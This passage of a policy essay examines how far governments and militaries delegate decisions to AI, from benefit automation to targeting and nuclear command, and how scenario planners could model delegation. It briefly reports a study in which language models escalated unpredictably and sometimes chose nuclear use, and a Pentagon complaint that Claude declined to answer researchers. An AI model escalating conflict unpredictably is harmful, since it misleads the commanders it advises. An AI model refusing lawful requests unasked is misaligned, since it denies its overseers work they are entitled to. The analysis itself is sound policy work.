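Records of who decided may not help much either. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But the system had marked each stage "batch", its label for an automatic step, and completed the stages within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

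Partial automation may even be worse than full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. This is only one study of older software, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding a person always makes a decision safer.

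Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. This should help if investigators must find evidence of intent, which MiDAS never checked for. Appeals also have to reach someone who can change the decision. In an opinion piece, The New Daily (2026) complains that reviewers in some current Australian programmes can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again.

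Other safeguards apply to the design of the system. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit them. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed much the same two decades earlier, along with hardship clauses that let people raise circumstances the program ignores. The New Daily says that nothing has changed since the commission reported. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, however, Carney thinks the legal reforms protect individual rights better, but argues that they do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

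### The case for automating

The old Dutch system was hardly fair to the girl who could sew. Software applies the same rule to everyone, whether or not they came by car. If the rule is wrong, an agency can find everyone affected, as Michigan did, whereas thousands of inconsistent human decisions would each have to be investigated separately.

Quick decisions on benefits matter to people without savings. If 2,000 workers claim benefits after a factory closes, and the office can decide 1,000 claims a week, the last claimant waits two weeks. If software can safely approve the simplest 1,600 claims on the first day, staff can decide the other 400 in two more days.

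Automation can also reach people who never apply. Since 2019, Estonia has used records it already holds to offer some family benefits before parents claim them. Australia could have used its data matching to look for people it had paid too little.

The case for delegating decisions to software is strongest when they are in people's favour, because a benefit paid by mistake costs the state a limited sum, while a mistaken penalty can bankrupt the person who receives it. Robodebt and MiDAS automated accusations, but an agency could instead let software approve claims on its own and send every refusal or accusation to an official with time to investigate.

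### Announcements and transferred powers

Governments now have ambitious plans for AI agents, including one the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026. Announcing a plan does not transfer authority to an agent, but a ministry does so if it lets an agent grant or refuse a licence and the decision takes legal effect before an official has looked at it.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" that would take over decisions on public contracts. Diella had previously been an assistant that helped people use the government's online services. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person despite the title. Diella's authority in practice would depend on how closely officials checked its choice of contractor.

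The UK has been more modest. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Such an assistant may gather facts and explain rules, but it doesn't decide whether anyone gets a benefit. Bad advice could still cost someone money by persuading them not to apply.

An American trial comes closer to handing over decisions. Since January 2026, Medicare has paid private companies in six states to use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before it agrees to cover them. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, but the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves, so they earn more when the clinician accepts a recommendation to refuse than when she overrules it. Adding some requests that should be approved to those recommended for refusal would show how often clinicians overrule a wrong recommendation.

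## Delegation in military functions

Armed forces, like benefit offices, can delegate some functions to AI agents and keep others. An army may let software order spare parts but require an officer to approve every shot. Military AI agents work in harsher conditions than a tax office's, because an enemy is trying to make them fail and their mistakes can kill people.

### Six functions

| Function | What software can take over | What a mistake can do |
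|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Ordering parts, driving supply vehicles | Leave a unit short of fuel |
| Intelligence sorting | Picking out the images and messages worth reading | Hide a threat or invent one |
| Target nomination | Proposing people or objects to attack | Put the wrong person on a list |
| Engagement | Deciding when to fire, and firing | Kill the wrong people immediately |
| Advice to commanders | Comparing plans and predicting responses | Lead a commander to a worse plan |
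| Nuclear command | Detecting an attack, passing on orders | Start a nuclear war |

How much the US military delegates to AI varies widely by function. In October 2026 the Army ordered faster work on autonomous supply boats, reconnaissance and artillery, which it wants units to have by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is also testing AI for managing classified information.

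The US military requires closer human oversight of some AI-written code than of some weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September a person has had to review and approve every AI-written change to safety-critical software. Yet the Navy has for decades had ship-mounted guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a person approving the shot.

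### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop". A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they start or approve the action. They are on the loop if the system acts alone while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can step in once the system is running. These arrangements roughly match the top three levels of the OECD scale.

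Like that scale, the terms describe how much autonomy is granted, not whether the person would catch a mistake. Suppose a defence system alerts its operator eight seconds before it fires, but he needs ten to work out whether the target is real. He is officially on the loop, but in practice he is out of it because the system fires before he can finish checking the target.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. A drone pilot who picks a target and then loses contact with the drone was in the loop for choosing the target but not for the final approach.

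The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes humans as in the loop in current practice and envisions systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also states that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official and the doctrine could both be right, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

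### Speed, jamming and numbers

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A pilot usually steers by a video link, which the other side tries to jam. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and software tracks it for the last stretch of the flight, even if the link fails.

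Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a force without autonomous navigation would need five times as many drones to reach the same number of targets. Outsiders can hardly check figures from a country at war, but even a much smaller gain would be a strong incentive to delegate navigation to AI.

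The software needs only modest capability for this. It has to track a shape that a person has already picked, which is far easier than working out whether a lorry carries soldiers or refugees. The pilot can no longer see or steer the drone at this point, so even a guidance program that loses its target a quarter of the time is a big improvement, though that failure rate would be poor in office work such as accounting.

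Jamming is also a reason for caution. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failures in which weapons hit unintended targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A drone that picks its own targets gives the enemy more to exploit than one that only follows a pilot's choice, and jamming may prevent anyone from recalling it.

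Like jamming, the need to fly many drones at once gives militaries a reason to delegate more control to them. A force with 100 pilots can fly 100 drones at once if each needs a pilot throughout. If one person can supervise ten, the force can fly 1,000, though each drone gets a tenth of the attention. A rival that accepts less supervision of each drone can send more of them than a cautious force can counter.

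Speed is a good argument for delegation when the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defence. It is a weaker argument for a planned strike on a building, which could usually be carried out a day later. A force that automates target nomination may want more targets for reasons unrelated to the enemy's pace, and could usually wait for someone to check them.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. They hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

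A British inquiry into the first shooting found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust its software.

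Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. The same software would look almost perfect in a trial with as many missiles as aircraft, so a crew would learn little from its trial score about how far to trust an alarm over Kuwait.

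The board judged that Patriot had succeeded at its main job, missile defense, in eight of nine engagements and had probably succeeded in the ninth. But the friendly-fire deaths led the board to recommend, within two years, giving operators more involvement and control, which would make delegation shallower.

An armed force suffers the losses from friendly fire itself, like the accounting firm that covers every loss. When software kills foreign civilians, the force loses much less, but a court or a superior can make up part of the difference by holding someone responsible. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, keeps commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties when their units use AI. A commander who could face a court martial over a program's mistake has good reason to ask how the program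 was tested. But if she approved 500 names in a day, a prosecutor might struggle to show that she should have noticed the one that was wrong.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute over target nomination concerns Israeli software called Lavender. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people.

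According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the lists after checking several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The demand for speed came from the officers' own commanders, who pressed for more targets.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said analysts had to independently examine each target and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

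By the military's account, Lavender sorted intelligence and analysts nominated the targets. The officers' account would mean that Lavender nominated the targets and the analysts kept little more than formal authority. A database can have real authority if the people who consult it don't check its contents, so calling Lavender a database doesn't show which account is right. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence.

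The time spent on each name matters because the list was so long. One person could spend 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or roughly ten years full-time. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, the system would have marked 3,700 people by mistake. A system with that error rate is moderately capable at best, and worse at its task than the invoice agent is at paying bills.

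### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to over-rely on AI. They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

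People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected how much they relied on the advice.

A short course might make an inexperienced officer worse at supervising AI by replacing her suspicion with too much confidence. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public looking at pictures with nothing at stake, whereas an air-defence crew has practised the task and may fear dying. Still, the Patriot crews trusted the software despite their training.

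### Escalation and nuclear command

Commanders also hold back authority because a machine's mistake could widen a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning. If the Soviet response to such warnings had been automatic, his judgment could not have affected it.

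AI advice could contribute to escalation even if a person makes every decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in the role of leaders of rival countries. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The study is weak evidence about AI advice in 2026 because the models are now old and it included no human commanders who could have ignored them.

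Governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit to AI delegation in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement did not provide for inspections and does not cover the warnings and advice that inform the decision. A broader American policy document from 2022 committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

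The American position has since become less clear. Guidance attached to Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds both Biden's memorandum and its guidance. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. A defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring a positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A presidential memorandum can't repeal an act of Congress, so the rescission is no evidence that the United States intends to delegate the decision.

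### American rules on autonomous weapons

US policy does not ban weapons that fire without a person's approval. The main rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot.

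The 2023 revision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 generally requires additional senior-level review of weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use (Breaking Defense, 2023). It exempts some supervised defensive systems, where speed is the strongest argument for delegation.

It also excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. Software that only nominates targets probably belongs to the last group. An American equivalent of Lavender could therefore be exempt from the review for autonomous weapons even if it greatly influenced whom the military attacks.

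Trump's memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the safeguards on AI in bombing are adequate. The requirements above come from the 2023 text, and any later revision may differ.

Allies use similar phrases. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education. None of these phrases specifies a minimum time for each check or the share of errors a supervisor must catch, so a force could formally satisfy all of them with a supervisor who misses nearly every error.

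The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

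The department is meanwhile preparing for much wider use. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command was then only a proposal, with a plan due to establish a path to it by October 2027. An internal memo has since set nearer deadlines for the preparatory work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

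### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a military delegates. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses" and that the company refused two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary but that current models were not reliable enough for them.

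On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. In August, a federal court in California ruled against him under one of those laws. The court found that he had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

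On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court read the second law as covering a supplier with no hostile intent and concluded that a refusal to accept a contract term had prompted the order. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

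Each side could argue that the model was too unreliable for what the other wanted. Anthropic doubted that it could safely choose targets on its own. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that it might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed, and pointed to a case in which Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency. Whether a refusal is a safeguard or a dangerous fault can depend on whether the order is lawful, so the two sides disagreed partly about who should decide which orders the software carries out.

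Trump's memorandum supports the government's position by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Suppliers can still refuse to sell a model, but if they sell it, they are much less able to limit its authority.

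The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation. That gives a rough idea of how long a large organisation can take to remove an AI system, though the court cases may have affected the timing. It doesn't show how much autonomy the department will give the models it uses instead.

### The Geneva conference

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without members agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

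Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, and limits on the rest.

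Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover AI systems that nominate targets if a person formally approves each strike. The treaty would probably cover engagement first, because an inspector could at least ask whether a weapon can fire without a human.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a new rule. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly can start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

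## Adding delegation to a scenario set

Planners can add depth of delegation to a scenario set without discarding their existing scenarios. They choose the functions and the time horizon, describe each level of delegation in observable terms, and combine those levels with levels of AI capability. They then remove impossible combinations, choose a few of the rest, and test policies against them.

### Whose delegation to measure

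Delegation "in the economy" is too broad to score, so planners need to pick particular functions. For example, a government planning unit preparing scenarios for 2032 might pick three: paying suppliers, refusing benefit claims and nominating military targets.

A single delegation axis would hide the differences between these three functions. A country might let agents pay nearly every bill while officials still decide every benefit claim, and an average score would put it in the middle, which describes neither function. The unit can instead score each function separately and use only one as the axis of any given grid. There is no good way to cover the whole country in one grid. Three functions with two levels of delegation each, crossed with two levels of capability, give 16 combinations, and any single delegation score would merge some that need different policies.

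A government also decides how much authority its own offices hand over, which makes delegation look more like a policy to test than an uncertainty. The unit can tell which it is by asking who decides. For a finance ministry, delegation by private firms is uncertain, and the unit can describe it assuming no new law is passed. For a defence ministry, delegation by rival forces is uncertain, while delegation by its own forces is an option to test. A welfare ministry considering automatic refusals should treat them as an option too. It could use effective oversight as its axis instead, since a minister can order officials to approve every refusal but can't ensure that they notice mistakes.

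A scenario's time horizon has to be long enough for delegation to become hard to reverse. If an office stops hiring clerks and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year, 85 per cent are left after one year but only 44 per cent after five. A one-year scenario would miss most of that loss. A longer horizon also makes the government's own choices less certain, because different ministers may be making them.

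### Anchors that people can check

An anchor describes what an organisation at a given level would look like. At the top of the Government Office for Science adoption axis, AI has "significant access and autonomy", and two analysts could easily disagree about whether a particular office fits that. Anchors work better when someone could settle the question with records or a drill. The unit might write these (the thresholds are invented):

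| Function | Shallow delegation | Deep delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | Agents draft payments and clerks send them. Clerks stop at least 40 of 50 planted errors. | Agents pay bills of up to £20,000 alone. Going back to manual payment would take over three months. |
| Refusing benefit claims | An official opens the file and contacts the claimant before each refusal. | A refusal takes legal effect before any official sees the file. |
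| Nominating targets | Software sorts images and analysts write the list. | Software writes the list and analysts spend under a minute on each name. |

Each anchor also needs a breadth, such as "in more than half of councils". Capability needs anchors for the same function. High capability might mean fewer than one error in 10,000 invoices, and moderate capability one to five errors in 100.

Some offices will match neither column. If clerks approve every payment but stop only three of 50 planted errors, delegation looks fairly shallow by procedure but deep by test result. The unit should decide beforehand that the test result counts for more, or optimistic analysts will score the office by its procedures. The unit can try out the anchors by having two people score the same ten offices separately, then rewriting any anchor on which they often disagree.

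### Why correlation does not make the axis redundant

Planners may wonder whether delegation needs its own axis if it tends to rise with capability. An example with invented probabilities shows how much they could miss by leaving it out. Suppose high and moderate capability each have a probability of 0.5, and deep delegation has a probability of 0.6 if capability is high and 0.3 if it is moderate.

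| | Deep delegation | Shallow delegation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Moderate capability** | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Deep delegation is twice as likely with high capability as with moderate capability, and the correlation between the two is

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.45) / √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.30.

A set with only the two matched cases, high capability with deep delegation and moderate capability with shallow delegation, would cover 65 per cent of the probability. It would omit highly capable systems that people give little authority (20 per cent) and moderately capable systems that they give wide authority (15 per cent).

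In this example, capability accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in delegation (the square of the correlation). If the unit learned that capability would be high, it should raise its probability of deep delegation only from 0.45 to 0.60. If it learned that delegation would be deep, there would still be a one in three chance that the systems would be only moderately capable.

The 35 per cent figure depends on the inputs. When each factor is equally likely to be high or low, the matched cases (both high or both low) omit (1 − ρ)/2 of the probability, where ρ is the correlation. They would omit about 17 per cent at 0.67, the correlation between capability and adoption in the UK government's scores, and 10 per cent at 0.8. Governments often prepare for emergencies less likely than that. The axis is redundant only if the correlation is close to 1 or the missing cases would not change any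 decision.

### What forecasters expect

Real forecasts could replace some of these invented numbers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups to forecast the American economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. The table gives the median economist's forecasts for 2030.

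| AI progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | Work hours assisted by generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 24.2% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Even then, the median economist expected about three-quarters of working hours to involve no generative AI. So if AI progress is rapid, economists expect something like capable systems that spread slowly, though on average they gave rapid progress only a 14 per cent chance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists slow and uneven diffusion among their reasons, along with an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

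Karger and colleagues also measured where the uncertainty in economists' forecasts came from. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about how far AI would progress accounted for 0.3 per cent of the total variance, and disagreement about what would happen at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

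This result supports having a scenario set describe what happens after a capability arrives separately from the capability itself, but it doesn't show that delegation is the missing factor. Economists could also have disagreed about new jobs or government policy. Some may have pictured different systems when they read the same description, which would make disagreement about capability look like disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues think this had little influence, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

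Assisted hours are a poor measure of delegation. When a clerk spends 50 hours a month checking an agent's payments, all 50 count as assisted. If the company stops checking, those hours drop out of the count, even though the agent now has more authority. A forecast that AI will assist in a quarter of working hours could therefore come true with either careful use everywhere or unsupervised agents in many offices.

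The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast of its 339 experts was for AI to assist 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. The economists forecast about 10 per cent when they weren't told to assume a scenario. The two groups are too different for an average of their forecasts to be meaningful, but both expect most work to be done without AI.

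One LEAP question comes closer to delegation because it concerns a whole job that passes to software. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 per cent of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. The public expected 12 per cent. The experts' figure would require the share to double roughly every year for six years. The forecast is weak evidence about delegation in offices, because driving is only one function and a firm that trusts a car to choose its route may not trust an agent with its bank account.

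The most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, has GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030. The economists' growth rates imply a smaller effect, with five years of rapid progress making the economy only about 6 or 7 per cent larger than five years of slow progress would. The two exercises use different baselines, and the gap could also come from different assumptions about what AI can do, how much firms use it, or both. A planner can't tell how much of the gap comes from delegation unless the scenarios vary it separately.

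### Asking a better question

None of these forecasts gives the probability that moderately capable agents will have wide authority, and separate forecasts of capability and delegation wouldn't either. In the example above, high capability has a probability of 0.50 and deep delegation 0.45. If the unit knew only those two figures, the unmatched cases could make up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the probability. The unit needs to know how likely deep delegation is at each level of capability.

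Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a related reason. Officials can't tell from a bare probability whether their decisions would change it. The unit could ask, "If the best affordable agents in 2032 make more than one error per 100 invoices, how likely is it that most councils will let agents pay them without approval?" It could then repeat the question for agents that make fewer than one error per 10,000 invoices, and ask how the answers would change under a new liability law.

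A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, noted that one question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each progress scenario in 2030. Someone who answers "30 per cent" may expect 30 per cent of the panel to choose that scenario, rather than give it a 30 per cent chance of happening. The commenter wasn't certain that this was an error, but the unit can avoid the problem by asking directly for the probability of a checkable event.

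### Striking out cells and choosing scenarios

The unit should strike out a combination only if it can state a mechanism that would prevent it. "No responsible agency would do that" isn't a mechanism, as Robodebt showed. For AI research, the unit could strike out deep delegation with stalled capability, because agents that did most of the research would probably improve their successors. It could keep that combination for invoices.

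Planners who strike out a cell should record the reason and what would make it stop applying. In 2024, a planner might have struck out most automatic refusals of benefit claims because British law restricted fully automated decisions. Parliament loosened that restriction the following year. If the planner had written down the reason, a later team would know which cell to restore.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a way to choose among the remaining combinations. ("Capability" in their title means what a government can do in a crisis.) They fix several two-ended axes in advance and look for a scenario in every combination, keeping the most severe one if several fit. This makes it harder for them to collect only the scenarios they already worry about. They give the example of the American government's 15 national planning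 scenarios. Twelve of these involved terrorism, which skewed the list of what agencies should prepare to do.

Covering every combination is practical for a two-by-two grid, but few officials would read the 64 scenarios that six axes produce. O'Reilly recommends repeating the scenario exercise with other pairs of uncertainties, so that participants never face more than four futures at once. A unit could cross capability with delegation in one workshop and capability with international relations in another, though it would then miss any effect that depends on all three.

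Another answer is to write a variant of an existing scenario. The unit could take Augmented Growth from the UK set, in which people stay involved in most decisions, and change only how much authority firms give their agents. If a policy works in one version and fails in the other, the difference must come from delegation. Some other details would have to change too, because firms that stop checking their agents' work need fewer staff. But the two versions would be much easier to compare than any two scenarios in the original set.

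The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to develop versions for their own sectors, so a variant fits how it wants officials to use the set. If every policy performs equally well in both versions, the unit should delete the variant, because reading it would take time without changing any decision.

### Testing a safety duty

Suppose the unit is comparing two hypothetical laws. The first, a capability duty, requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities and secure it against theft once it passes a set score. The second, an authority duty, requires any organisation that lets an agent make large payments or legally binding decisions to show that people would catch the agent's mistakes and could take the work back.

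| | Capability duty | Authority duty |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability, shallow delegation** | Applies to the developer. | Fails. It never applies, although criminals could steal or misuse the model. |
| **High capability, deep delegation** | Applies to the developer, but nobody examines the office's checks. | Applies to the office, which may be unable to tell whether the model has aims of its own. |
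| **Moderate capability, deep delegation** | Fails. It never applies, although errors go out unchecked. | Applies to the office. |
| **Moderate capability, shallow delegation** | Does not apply, and there is little need. | Does not apply, and there is little need. |

With only the matched cases, officials could hardly distinguish the two laws, because both apply when capability is high and delegation deep, and neither applies when capability is moderate and delegation shallow. They might choose the capability duty because it is simpler to enforce, without noticing that it would never apply to a council whose cheap agent pays the wrong people. Under the invented probabilities, the capability duty fails in 15 per cent of cases and the authority duty in 20 per cent. These percentages don't show which law is better, because the two failures do different kinds of damage.

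The capability duty could also miss some highly capable systems, such as a narrow program that pays invoices almost perfectly but might score badly on a general test of AI models. Even where the duty should apply, people may disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI developers publish substantially different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has passed one.

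Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on how AI capabilities develop and whether this changes existing risks, and basing help for workers on what happens in the labour market. The safety advice is sensible for new dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but a policy based only on it would not address the risk from an old model that gains access to a bank account, because the model's capability hasn't changed.

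The authority duty also has practical weaknesses. A company could keep a clerk who approves everything and argue that its agent has no authority. It could also split a £100,000 payment limit among ten agents with £10,000 each. The law would therefore have to count an approval step as human control only if the clerk catches errors planted as a test, and add together the limits of all a company's agents.

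A delegation duty would also cost more to enforce than a capability duty, which might cover only a few developers. Inspecting 10,000 offices for two days a year each would take about 100 full-time inspectors. Parliament could reduce the cost by exempting offices whose agents handle small sums, but 10,000 small offices that use the same model could still fail together.

Passing both laws would cover each of the cells where one of them fails, but the government might lack the resources for both and need a rule for choosing. Mengesha and colleagues describe several, including "no-regret", which favours measures that help in many scenarios and don't backfire, and a rule that considers only the worst cases. In their small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. They rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each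 at most twice, so they treat the ranking as an illustration. If a larger study found the same, governments could start some preparations before agreeing on which risks matter most.

The safety duties are harder to rank this way, because someone who mainly fears the theft of a frontier model would prefer the capability duty, while someone who mainly fears another Robodebt would prefer the authority duty.

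### Early signs and how they mislead

After choosing scenarios, the unit needs to know which one the world is moving towards. It will need to assess this more than once because, as the Government Office for Science points out, the world could move from one scenario into another. Useful signs of deeper delegation appear before agents gain more authority, when suppliers change their products or governments change their rules.

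| Domain | Early sign of deeper delegation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Software suppliers let agents pay without approval by default. | Customers may switch approval back on. |
| Economy | Offices stop hiring junior staff for work that agents do. | Business may simply be poor. |
| Public administration | Parliament permits fully automated decisions. | Agencies may never use the power, or officials may already sign without reading. |
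| Public administration | Each official decides more cases a day. | The cases may be simpler. |
| Armed forces | New doctrine expects systems to act first while people watch. | Commanders may still insist on approving each action. |
| Armed forces | Analysts approve more targets an hour. | Better intelligence may make a proper check quicker. |

Job cuts are among the most visible economic signs of delegation to AI, but also among the least reliable. O'Reilly cites a warning from Deutsche Bank analysts that companies would blame AI for redundancies made for other reasons, and research finding that some companies were cutting staff because of what AI might do later. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects community predictions, gives a median forecast that American employment will be 1 per cent higher in 2027, 0.5 per cent lower in 2030 and 4 per cent lower in 2035. Employment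 could fall that much because agents draft faster while people still check every draft, or because nobody checks the agents' work at all.

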